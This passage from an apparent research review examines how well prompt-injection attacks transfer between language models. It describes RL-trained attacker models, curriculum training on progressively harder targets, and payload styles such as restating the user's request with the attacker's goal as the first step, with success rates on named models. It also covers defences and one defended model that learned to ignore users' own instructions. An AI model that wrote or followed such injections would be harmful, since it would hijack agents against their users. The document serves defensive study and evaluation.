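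With 100 test goals, each rate has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points, but training is a larger source of uncertainty. Wen and colleagues found that an attacker model tends to settle on one style of wording and reuse it for every goal, and that different random seeds lead to different styles. One of their attacker models put polite sentences before and after the unchanged goal, and they note that someone could discard the model and keep those sentences as a template. A row of the table may therefore describe the transfer of a single template, and another training run on the same target might have produced one that transfers quite differently.

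Rewarding the attacker model for variety did not stop it from reusing the same core wording. The model raised its diversity scores by changing the capitalization or adding irrelevant questions.

Training also requires many queries, because it tests eight payloads for each of 310 goals in each of 40 passes through the data, or about 99,000 payloads in total. Wen and colleagues think providers may detect and ban such use, and suggest that attackers could do part of the work on local substitutes. But the attacker trained only on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0 to 2% on six of the seven closed models, so an easily hijacked substitute was of little use by itself.

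### One suffix moved across models and tasks

Chen and colleagues deal with missing rewards differently in AutoInject. Their attacker model, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, writes a suffix of up to 30 tokens, and the software appends it to AgentDojo's important-instructions template. GPT-4o-mini then compares each new suffix with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is better. The reward is

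R = 0.7 × (attacker's goal achieved) + 0.3 × (user's task completed) + γ × (GPT-4o-mini's estimate)

The weight γ starts at 0.8 and drops to 0.1 halfway through the query budget. GPT-4o-mini's estimates can differ within a group even when every payload fails, so the advantages are no longer all zero. However, GPT-4o-mini rates the suffixes without access to the target's replies, so early in training the attacker model mostly learns to write suffixes that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. Even so, the comparisons raised success on GPT-5-nano in the banking tasks from 25.0% to 36.6%.

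For the transfer tests, Chen and colleagues optimized suffixes on GPT-5-nano, using five banking cases on which the attack had worked well and three random seeds, for a total of 15 runs. They kept each run's suffix the same in every test. For comparison, they trained RL-Hammer on GPT-5-nano with 114 banking cases, also using three seeds. RL-Hammer's attacker model writes a new payload for each test case.

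One test kept a single attacker goal and varied the user's request across all 16 banking tasks. The other used eight pairs of user task and attacker goal, two from each AgentDojo application.

| Target | One goal, 16 banking tasks: AutoInject | One goal, 16 banking tasks: RL-Hammer | Eight mixed pairs: AutoInject | Eight mixed pairs: RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
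| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.0% |

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same kind of suffix succeeded 1.7% of the time in one test and 55.8% in the other, probably because the attacker's goals differed. Two of the eight pairs in the second test, both banking pairs, use the same goal as the first test. If the suffixes did as poorly on those two as in the first test, they must have succeeded about 74% of the time on the other six. A transfer rate from GPT-5-nano to Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore means little unless the attacker's goals are reported with it.

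The successes on the mixed pairs would also have been easy to notice, because Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the user's task in only 6.7% of those runs, compared with 50% without an attack. With one goal on banking tasks, it completed the user's task 34.6% of the time, but the attack almost never worked there.

Chen and colleagues report that AutoInject's advantage over RL-Hammer on the mixed pairs is statistically significant on these four targets. RL-Hammer did better on GPT-5-nano itself (25.0% against 10.0%), but all its successes there were on the two banking pairs, which resemble its training cases. The samples are small. AutoInject's 55.8% is 67 successes in 120 attempts, and each of RL-Hammer's 4.2% results on the mixed pairs is one success in 24. RL-Hammer also trained with only 3,900 queries here, a small fraction of what Wen and colleagues used.

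All 120 attempts use the same eight pairs, so more runs would not remove the main uncertainty. The paper reports 55.8% plus or minus 14.1 points, but the 14.1 is the standard deviation between runs. Treating the eight pairs as a random sample of possible tasks gives a 95% interval of about 26 to 82%, even if the runs had measured each pair perfectly.

The transfer tables also don't include a test of the template without a suffix. The template alone succeeds on almost a quarter of AgentDojo cases on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so part of the apparent transfer may come from the template rather than the suffix.

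The same problem affects a group of suffixes, built around a repeated liturgical word, that Chen and colleagues single out for working on several models. The most successful one worked on 70 of 949 pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 53 on GPT-4o-mini and 2 on GPT-5-nano. Its rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.4%, is less than a third of the template's own rate on that model. If the count covers only the pairs on which the search happened to try this suffix, it is not a transfer rate. Chen and colleagues suspect the word came from example suffixes in the attacker model's prompt, which they had asked Claude to write.

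### Training on a sequence of harder models

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper that shares three authors with *Climbing the Hill*, describes two problems that arise when an attacker model's payloads succeed only rarely. The model copies the few payloads that worked until its output is nearly uniform, so it stops finding new ones. The many failures also outweigh the few successes in each training update.

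PISmith modifies GRPO by adding a reward for varied output when variety drops too low, and by multiplying the advantage of a success by up to about five when successes are rare. On GPT-5-nano in InjecAgent, it succeeded in 95% of single attempts, compared with 86% for RL-Hammer and 11% for plain GRPO. These attackers trained on the model they were tested on, so the figures are not transfer rates. PISmith cannot solve the cold-start problem, because when no attempt succeeds the advantage is zero, and multiplying it has no effect.

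Yin and colleagues confirmed this in *Climbing the Hill*, using Qwen3-4B as the attacker model and GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra as targets. An attacker trained with PISmith directly on either target failed in all 5,600 attempts on AgentDyn. They therefore used PISmith to train the attacker on a curriculum of increasingly robust models, starting each stage from the attacker that the previous stage had produced.

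| Training sequence | Evaluated on | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna only | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra only | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna, then GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

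The training sequence works only if the attacker can occasionally beat the next model before training on it. Yin and colleagues checked this by freezing the attacker before each stage and testing it on the next target. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts on GPT-5.6-Terra. After training on GPT-5.6-Luna as well, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts (about 34), across 11 of the 180 training cases. That was enough for the final stage to raise the number of training cases it could win within ten attempts from 11 to 105 of the 180.

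GPT-4o-mini was a poor first step, probably because training against it produced the wrong kind of payload. In the examples Yin and colleagues publish, the attacker trained against GPT-4o-mini explicitly cancels the user's task, while the attacker trained against GPT-5-nano keeps the task and presents the attacker's goal as a step that must come first. Robust models have learned to reject open contradictions of the user. One example for each attacker is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the failure of handwritten override messages on newer models.

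An independent experiment only partly matches these results. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 36% success for RL-Hammer on GPT-5.6-Luna, whereas Yin and colleagues got 0% on the same model. Two differences may explain the gap. Shilov and colleagues tested on InjecAgent's single-step cases instead of AgentDyn's longer tasks, and they used GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's small open model, as the easy target instead of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-OSS-20B has instruction hierarchy training, so it may prepare the attacker better for Luna, as GPT-5-nano did in the curriculum.

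Shilov and colleagues also tested transfer from an open substitute to a closed model by the same developer. An attacker trained on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 95% of the time against that model but only 1% against GPT-5.6-Luna. Attackers trained on two versions of GPT-OSS-20B hardened against injection reached 6% on Luna. With 100 test goals, the difference between 1% and 6% could be due to chance.

Transfer was much better in the other direction. The attacker trained on Luna succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, a model it had never queried, compared with 16% for InjecAgent's static attack. It also succeeded 87% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, but that isn't transfer, because GPT-OSS-20B had served as its easy target.

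### Models outside the curriculum

Yin and colleagues then froze the attacker from the three-stage curriculum and ran it on models it had never trained on. Before this training, the Qwen3-4B attacker had an ASR@10 of 0.2% on Muse-Spark-1.2 and 0.0% on the other four models in the first five rows of the table.

| Target | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@10 on tasks outside the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
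| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 32% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 31% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (last training target) | 18.3% | 45.0% | 39% |

This is strong evidence that an attacker model's skill can transfer to models it has never queried. The untrained attacker is a fair baseline, and its near-zero scores show that the goals were not easy for just any writer. The static template also failed on the first five models.

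The last column, calculated from Yin and colleagues' separate results for each part of AgentDyn, is the stricter test because both the task and the model are new to the attacker. It covers only the 380 shopping and daily-life tasks, while the overall rates also include the 180 GitHub tasks the attacker trained on. Compared with the overall rates, the rates in the last column drop most for GPT-6-Luna and GLM-5.3-flash, and hardly at all for Gemini 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek-v4-flash.

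OpenAI developed GPT-6-Luna and all three training targets, so success on Luna may partly reflect similarities between models from one developer. The other four models in the first five rows come from four other developers, so this explanation does not apply to them. A shared developer also does not guarantee transfer. GPT-5.6-Sol belongs to the same series as two of the training targets but has the lowest rate in the table. Yin and colleagues describe Sol as the most robust model in that series and say they lacked the budget to train on it.

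ASR@10 can also overstate the danger of a payload planted once. A single attempt succeeds 21.4% of the time on GPT-6-Luna. If the ten attempts on each case were independent, at least one would succeed about 91% of the time, but the measured ASR@10 is 47.3%, so the successes are concentrated on certain cases. All ten payloads fail on about half the cases.

The transferred attacker also succeeded in fewer than half as many cases as it did after training on the target itself. When Yin and colleagues continued training it on Muse-Spark-1.2, its ASR@10 there rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Transfer still helped, because the further training needed early successes that an untrained attacker would rarely have found.

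Changing the target model's reasoning effort mattered less than changing the benchmark. Yin and colleagues found that the attacker trained at medium effort had an ASR@10 of 48.4% against GPT-5.6-Terra at low reasoning effort, 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high. On AgentDojo, which the attacker had never trained on, its ASR@10 against Terra was 29.9%, ranging from 17.7% on the office tasks to 91.4% on the Slack tasks.

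Yin and colleagues report only one attacker from the full curriculum. As in RL-Hammer, a different training run might have produced a style of payload that transfers better or worse. They also do not report how the attackers from the earlier stages perform on other developers' models, so it is unclear whether training on GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.6-Luna, without Terra, would have been enough for the transfer.

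### What the attacker model knows about the case

The curriculum attacker writes new payloads for every case, so its results do not show that one string works on many models. Its prompt contains the user's exact request, the attacker's goal and a description of where the text will appear. In the published example, the final attacker repeats the user's request almost word for word as a list of numbered steps, with the attacker's goal as the first step.

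Someone who plants text on a public web page could not write this payload, because it depends on the visitor's exact request. The results apply better to an attacker who can guess the request, for example because a company's agent handles every invoice the same way. Yin and colleagues did not test the attacker without the user's request in its prompt. RL-Hammer's attacker works from the goal alone in InjecAgent, but that benchmark gives the agent only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use.

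The curriculum also relied on closed models as substitutes. An attacker who trained this way would never query Gemini 3.6 Flash or DeepSeek-v4-flash, but would have to send OpenAI's models a long series of injections, which OpenAI could detect. The results from Shilov and colleagues suggest that replacing those models with a small open one would eliminate much of the transfer, at least to GPT-5.6-Luna.

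## Models trained to resist injected instructions

Developers who train a model against injection hope it will ignore both known kinds of payload and payloads written after training ended. Only resistance to the new payloads would reduce the transfer of new attacks. Most published evaluations either use benchmarks built from old templates, which test resistance to known payloads, or optimize attacks on the finished model, which shows what an attacker with access to the target can do. Neither approach measures the transfer of new attacks, so the evidence on transfer to hardened models comes from a handful of experiments.

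### Ranking the sources of instructions

Eric Wallace and five colleagues at OpenAI described instruction hierarchy training in 2024. *GPT-Red* (2026), a paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues on OpenAI's newer methods, explains that developers can train with written examples of the right behaviour, or with reinforcement learning that rewards the model for behaving properly on malicious inputs. IH-Challenge, which Chuan Guo and colleagues published in 2026, supplies cases for such training. Each case has an instruction in a privileged message and an empty slot in a less privileged one, where an attacker writes text meant to make the model break the instruction.

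Closed models have had mixed results in tests of how well they prioritize their inputs when attacked with handwritten payloads. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) ran handwritten payloads against four closed models on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and SEP. In AgentDojo, the attacker wants a harmful tool call. SEP is a set of about 9,100 text tasks with a harmless, unrelated request planted in the text. For SEP, they delivered the text as the output of a dummy tool, so that each model could apply whatever low priority its developers had trained it to give tool output. An attack on SEP succeeds if any of six handwritten formats works.

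| Model | Attack success on SEP | Attack success on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.6% | 2.3% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro almost never made the attacker's tool call, but they carried out the harmless request on SEP more than half the time. Their training seems to have made them better at resisting unexpected actions than at resisting instructions in tool output generally. Some of the SEP successes may be spurious, because SEP's official test looks for a telltale word in the reply, and *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) found that test unreliable.

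New payloads also got past the hierarchy in agents, as the 22% success rate of the replayed *LLMail-Inject* emails on GPT-5 showed.

### A separate channel for untrusted text

A model can rank its inputs only if the software marks which text is untrusted. StruQ, a method by Sizhe Chen and three colleagues, gives that text its own message type. The application passes the model a list of messages with roles, and the library that assembles the input prevents text in the data message from starting a message of another type. An attacker can still imitate the markers between messages or write a fake reply, so developers must also train the model to treat everything in the data message as information rather than instructions.

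*SecAlign* (2024) does this with preference training. The researchers take an ordinary instruction and its data, for instance a request for a recipe and the name of a dish, and add an unrelated instruction to the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga. They then pair two replies to this input. The preferred reply y⁺ gives the recipe, and the rejected reply y⁻ answers the question about yoga. The training minimizes

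L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the input with the injection, π is the model in training, π₀ is the same model before training, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the recipe becomes more likely than it was before training and the answer about yoga becomes less likely. The SecAlign paper reports strong security even against optimized attacks not included in training, though it does not describe the method as a complete solution.

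Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues later found that SecAlign could teach a shortcut. Its training injections all came at the end of the data, and Llama 3.3 70B learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction at the start of a task is the user's own request, and the model sometimes answered it with an empty reply. The trained model completed only 6.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, but its attack success rate there was 0%. A test that counted only successful attacks would have rated it perfectly secure, although it had learned to ignore instructions based on their position rather than their source.

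Meta-SecAlign's revised training method puts 45% of the training injections at the end of the data and 45% at the beginning. The remaining 10% imitate a finished reply followed by a new instruction. The model itself writes both replies in each pair before this training begins, so that it doesn't learn another model's style. With these changes, the model completed 84.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks.

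After the training, the success rate of handwritten attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 99.7% to 4.0% on SEP, from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, and from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo. The SEP formats include override messages, which were not among the training injections, so the model learned something beyond the formats it had trained on. GCG, which searched with full access to the model's weights, still succeeded 47.1% of the time on AlpacaFarm, another set of text tasks, down from 98.1% before the training.

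AutoInject also did better than the static templates on Meta-SecAlign-70B. Chen and colleagues, who developed AutoInject, tested 32 pairs, combining the two hardest user tasks with the four hardest attacker goals in each AgentDojo application. AutoInject succeeded on seven pairs (21.9%), while five of the six templates never succeeded and the sixth succeeded once (3.1%). Because there were so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for AutoInject is wide, from about 11 to 39%.

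AutoInject trained separately on each pair and could query Meta-SecAlign-70B up to 260 times, with the outcome of every attempt as feedback, so its result on that model is not evidence of transfer. Chen and colleagues left Meta-SecAlign out when they tested finished suffixes from GPT-5-nano on other models. The *LLMail-Inject* emails, which worked on a Meta SecAlign model 32% of the time, are better evidence of transfer. But there is no rate for the same model before it was trained to resist injections, so that figure doesn't measure how much the training helped.

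### Feedback on every token

Peng and colleagues attribute Meta-SecAlign's weakness to training on whole replies. A hijacked model often answers the user and carries out the planted request in the same reply. Preference training does not cover this mixed reply, which is neither the preferred reply (y⁺) nor the rejected one (y⁻). Reinforcement learning with one reward per reply penalizes the whole reply, including the correct part.

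Their method, SecOPD, scores each token separately. The model in training receives the input with the injection and writes a reply. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, receives the same input without the injection and calculates how likely it would have been to write each of those tokens. The score of token zₜ is

Aₜ = log π_teacher(zₜ | clean input, earlier tokens) − log π(zₜ | injected input, earlier tokens)

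Suppose the model gives the first word of the attacker's sentence a probability of 50%, while the teacher, which never received the injection, gives it 0.1%. The score is log(0.001/0.5), or about −6.2, and training makes that word much less likely. A word from the proper answer might get 50% from the model and 60% from the teacher, for a score of about +0.2. The teacher also receives the tokens already written, so after the first few words of the attacker's sentence it may well predict the rest. Most of the penalty should therefore fall where the reply departs from the user's task.

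SecOPD is a training method that needs neither a judge nor a strong attacker. Peng and colleagues used it to train Qwen3.6-27B on about 19,000 examples from a public instruction data set, most of which had a plain injection at the beginning or end of the data. They compared it with two other ways of training the same model. For each version, they trained a new attacker model with PISmith and let it try ten payloads on each of 1,024 SEP cases.

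| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Six handwritten formats on SEP | Attacker trained on that version, SEP (ASR@10) | Template on AgentDojo | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| One reward per reply | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

The version trained with one reward per reply had the lowest attack success rate on AgentDojo but also completed the fewest ordinary tasks. On SEP, it resisted handwritten injection formats but not an attacker trained against it.

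The absolute figures depend on details of the test. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues report 6.4% on SEP for Meta-SecAlign on the same Qwen model, while Peng and colleagues report 28.9%. Chen's group had disabled the model's reasoning, and the two groups may have judged success differently. The ranking of the methods in Peng and colleagues' table is more reliable than any single rate.

### When the attack adapts to the defence

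Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger adaptive attacks get past existing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers can train only on attacks that already exist, while the attacker can study the finished defence. One of the paper's methods is an evolutionary search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising payloads. According to Chen and colleagues, the search allows 800 queries, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite payloads, and gives the attacker the target's full replies.

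On Qwen3.6-27B defended with Meta-SecAlign, the handwritten formats succeeded on 28.9% of SEP cases, while the attacker trained on the model succeeded on 94.0%, almost as many as on the undefended version. Adapting an attack to the model is not enough by itself, since Peng and colleagues also tried a handwritten attack that replaced the model's message markers with similar-looking tokens chosen for its vocabulary, and it succeeded only 5.5% of the time.

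An adaptive attack's success also depends on the resources behind it. Chen and colleagues reimplemented the evolutionary search with the same small attacker model and 260-query budget as AutoInject, and without the target's replies. On GPT-5-nano in the banking tasks, it succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 36.6% for AutoInject. They suggest that the original search was stronger partly because it used a much more capable rewriting model. A low success rate for one adaptive attack therefore doesn't show how well a better one would do.

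Yin and colleagues ran their curriculum attacker on the SecOPD model without querying it beforehand. On AgentDyn, the attacker succeeded in 49.0% of single attempts, compared with 3.6% for the static template, and its ASR@10 was 87.1%. The same attacker model without its training never succeeded. Familiarity with the tasks doesn't explain the result, since the ASR@10 was 80.0% on the GitHub tasks from the attacker's training and about 90%, calculated from the separate results, on the shopping and daily-life tasks that were new to it.

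An attacker trained on the SecOPD model had an ASR@10 of 9.0% on SEP, while one that had never queried the model had 87.1% on AgentDyn. The benchmarks explain some of this surprising gap, since SEP asks for a change to a text reply and AgentDyn asks for a tool call during a long task. The cold-start problem may explain more of it, since PISmith had already failed because of it when the attacker trained directly on GPT-5.6-Luna. If the cold-start problem also occurred on SEP, the 9.0% partly reflects a badly trained attacker, and the SecOPD model is less secure than the figure suggests.

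The style of the payloads may matter too. SecOPD and Meta-SecAlign train on planted instructions unrelated to the user's request. The curriculum attacker's payloads restate the user's request with an extra first step, so they resemble a clarification of the task. A model that has learned to ignore unrelated instructions may still follow these payloads. Adding such payloads to SecOPD's training and repeating the experiment would test this explanation.

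A great deal of transfer remained with SecOPD in place, but Yin and colleagues did not include the undefended Qwen3.6-27B among their targets, so their experiment can't show whether the defence lowered transfer. Peng and colleagues had warned that future attacks might break their model.

### Training against an attacker model

Developers can also collect training payloads from an attacker model instead of writing them. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming, describes this as common practice in industry and research. Developers run the attacker on the current model, gather the payloads that work, and train the model to ignore them and finish the user's task. By December 2025, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to find injections that worked against its browser agent, as it reported in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*.

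GPT-Red, the attacker model that OpenAI announced in July 2026, learns through self-play, training at the same time as the models it attacks. In each round, the software picks an ordinary agent task, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking a simulated secret. GPT-Red may alter one tool response or a few unimportant files. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original tool response. It can also test drafts on the defending model and revise them based on what that model does.

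GPT-Red then submits a final payload. If the payload breaks the rules, for example by ignoring the required format of a tool response, GPT-Red gets no reward. Otherwise the software inserts it and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works, and the defender gets one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Wallace and colleagues give two reasons for this design. Fixed collections of attacks are small, so models trained on them overfit to their patterns and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. An attacker trained against one defender learns that defender's quirks, so they trained GPT-Red against a varied group. They also wanted GPT-Red to write many styles of attack. RL-Hammer's attackers tended to use a single style, and a model trained against them would get little preparation for any other.

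OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections from the finished GPT-Red. Less capable precursors had helped to train earlier production models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement, gives several measurements:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the model's own reasoning | Over 95% success on GPT-5.1, under 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
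| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% success on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the best production model of four months earlier |
| Copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target | GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, human attackers in 13% |

The first two rows show that the training worked against attacks OpenAI already had. An early version of GPT-Red had found the fake chain-of-thought attacks, and OpenAI then trained against payloads from later versions. The 0.05% rate comes from scenarios outside the training set, but with the same attacker that supplied the training payloads. It is also an average over single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 1,400 of them for an even chance of at least one success. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red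 found at least one working attack on an older model, so comparing it with the 0.05% does not measure improvement.

None of these results measures transfer to an unseen model. GPT-Red does well on new models partly because it can query them before it submits an attack. When prompted for a single attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants in the Arena scenarios, and it did better once it could query the target. The closest OpenAI comes to reporting transfer is an attack on a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red developed payloads on a simulated copy, then used them on the real system and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. The simulation closely mirrored the real agent, so the attack transferred between deployments but not, as far as OpenAI reports, between models.

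Yin and colleagues' attacker, which had never trained on GPT-5.6-Sol, reached an ASR@10 of only 7.3% against it. Most of those successes were on the GitHub tasks the attacker had trained on. Sol also finished 75.0% of the users' tasks during the attacks, so it wasn't resisting by doing nothing. This suggests that Sol's resistance extends to payloads from an attacker that OpenAI had not trained it on. How much of that resistance comes from training with GPT-Red is unclear, because no one has published a version of Sol without that training.

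The smaller models in the series did much worse against the same attacker, which had an ASR@10 of 93.8% on Luna and 45.0% on Terra. The attacker had queried both models during training, so these are not transfer rates. But OpenAI's headline figures are for Sol, so a developer who builds on a smaller model can't assume the same protection.

### Two versions of the same model

Researchers can test whether training a model to resist injections reduces the transfer of new payloads by running one attacker on the model before and after that training, without letting the attacker query either version. Yin and colleagues came close to this test with Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 and its successor, version 1.3, which Meta says resists prompt injection better. They used the curriculum attacker, trained only on OpenAI's models, and the same attacker after further training on Muse-Spark-1.2. Parentheses mark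 results on a model the attacker was trained on.

| Attack | ASR@1 on version 1.2 | ASR@1 on version 1.3 | ASR@10 on version 1.2 | ASR@10 on version 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important-instructions template | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Attacker trained on OpenAI's models | 14.2% | 6.7% | 35.5% | 22.0% |
| Same attacker, then trained on version 1.2 | (61.9%) | 45.4% | (82.3%) | 73.9% |

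The attacker trained only on OpenAI's models gives the cleaner comparison, because it had seen neither version in training. Its single-attempt success rate fell by about half between them. This is some of the best evidence that a developer's changes can reduce the transfer of payloads that weren't written in advance. Success also fell when the Arena payloads were replayed, from 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

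Neither comparison isolates the effect of injection-resistance training, since a new version differs from the old one in many ways. The attacker's success also fell unevenly between the Muse-Spark versions. Its single-attempt success rate dropped from 14.4% to 1.9% on the daily-life tasks but rose slightly, from 5.1% to 7.2%, on the shopping tasks. A single attacker with its own habits of wording produced all of these payloads, and a different attacker's success might have fallen by more or less.

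The fall from 61.9% to 45.4% is harder to interpret, because the attacker had trained on version 1.2 and would be expected to do somewhat worse on any other model, even one no more robust. It still succeeded almost seven times as often per attempt on version 1.3 as the attacker that had trained only on OpenAI's models. The advantage also held on unfamiliar tasks, where its ASR@10 on version 1.3 was about 69%, calculated from the separate results.

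For an attacker who can't query a new model, its predecessor may therefore be a much better substitute than another developer's model, even after the new model's developer has worked on resistance. If a provider keeps selling the old version after releasing a stronger one, attackers can test their payloads on the old version.

The template scored 0.0% on both versions. A developer who tested only with it would have missed both the improvement in version 1.3 and the attacks that still worked.

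## Why some payloads transfer and others do not

An attacker model trained on Muse-Spark-1.2 did well against version 1.3, while gibberish optimized on Qwen3-4B almost never worked on GPT-5. Researchers have proposed four explanations for these differences. One is that wording any reader can understand should transfer better than odd tokens fitted to one model's weights. Another is that models have the same weaknesses because they share training data or methods. Some researchers think that weaknesses are nested, so that whatever beats the most robust model also beats the rest. Transfer may also depend on whether a payload's format matches the one the target's developers used in training.

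These explanations are compatible, but different kinds of evidence support them. An experiment that changes only one factor is stronger evidence than a pattern across models that differ in many ways.

| Explanation | Main evidence | Does it cover injections? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning carries over, token noise does not | Comparisons of attacks that differ in several ways | Yes |
| Similar models share weaknesses | Correlation, and an experiment that made models more alike | The experiment covers only jailbreaks |
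| Weaknesses are nested | Correlation | Yes |
| Matching formats carry over | An experiment that swapped the format | Yes |

### Meaning and token noise

A payload written as an administrator's notice relies on ideas that every chat model has learned. Another model's tokenizer may split the words differently, but they still mean the same thing. The effect of a GCG string depends on how its particular tokens interact inside one network, so changing the tokenizer or weights can eliminate that effect.

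The results from Li, Zhang and colleagues fit this account. Their GCG strings and recombined human payloads did equally well on the source model, but the human payloads transferred far better. However, the two kinds of payload differed in how they were developed as well as in readability. The parts of the human payloads had worked on an online game's chatbots before anyone tried them on the source model, while GCG had optimized its strings on the source model alone. A fairer test would develop both kinds of payload on the same number of models.

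*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports a more extreme case, for jailbreaks. The experiment optimized a soft prompt, a sequence of 80 vectors fed to the model in place of words, and then tried it on other models that use vectors of the same length. Soft prompts that worked on the source model seemed to have no effect on the others, although text jailbreaks often transfer. A likely reason is that the vectors have meaning only in one model's internal coordinates, whereas text can work across models because they all learned from similar text. GCG strings fall in between, because they are text but were optimized using one model's weights.

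Gibberish does sometimes transfer, however. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the reason inside four small open models. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 jailbreak suffixes per model. They also calculated each model's refusal direction v, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. The push of a suffix is

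push = ⟨a(request), v⟩ − ⟨a(request + suffix), v⟩

where a is the activation at the end of the input and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which here measures how far the activation extends along v. A large push means that the suffix moves the model's representation of a harmful request towards that of a harmless one.

Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transferred better when they pushed a model's activations more strongly away from the direction associated with refusal. A string that means nothing to a person can therefore have a consistent effect on a model. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix found for one would work on the other. The researchers also used these findings to make existing attacks more successful.

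This mechanism may not apply to injections, which often trigger no refusal. The closest equivalent would be how far a payload moves the model's representation of tool output towards that of a user's request. The classifiers of Ye and colleagues could estimate this shift.

### Models that represent text alike

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model, recorded one activation per prompt, and linked each prompt to the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is the number of links they have in common divided by the number that appear in either:

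m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

Here G and G′ are the two models' sets of links. If 50 of every prompt's 100 neighbours were the same in both models, the models' similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33.

They then tested the same 10,329 jailbreak inputs on every model, with ten replies to each, and calculated how well an input's average score on one model (the source) predicted success on another (the target). Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that an input that succeeded on the target had scored higher on the source than one that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Unlike a raw transfer rate, AUROC does not rise just because more inputs succeed on the target, which makes it much better for comparing models with different base rates.

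Payloads never transferred poorly between very similar models, but they also transferred well between some dissimilar ones. Similarity and transfer were more strongly correlated among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, similar models often come from the same family and share much of their data and post-training, so the correlation does not show which of these matters.

To test whether similarity between models causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more alike. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model, the student, on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the student on refusals it had generated itself, to preserve its safety training. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. After this training,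 jailbreaks that worked strongly on the student succeeded more often on the teacher, as did suffixes that GCG had optimized on the student.

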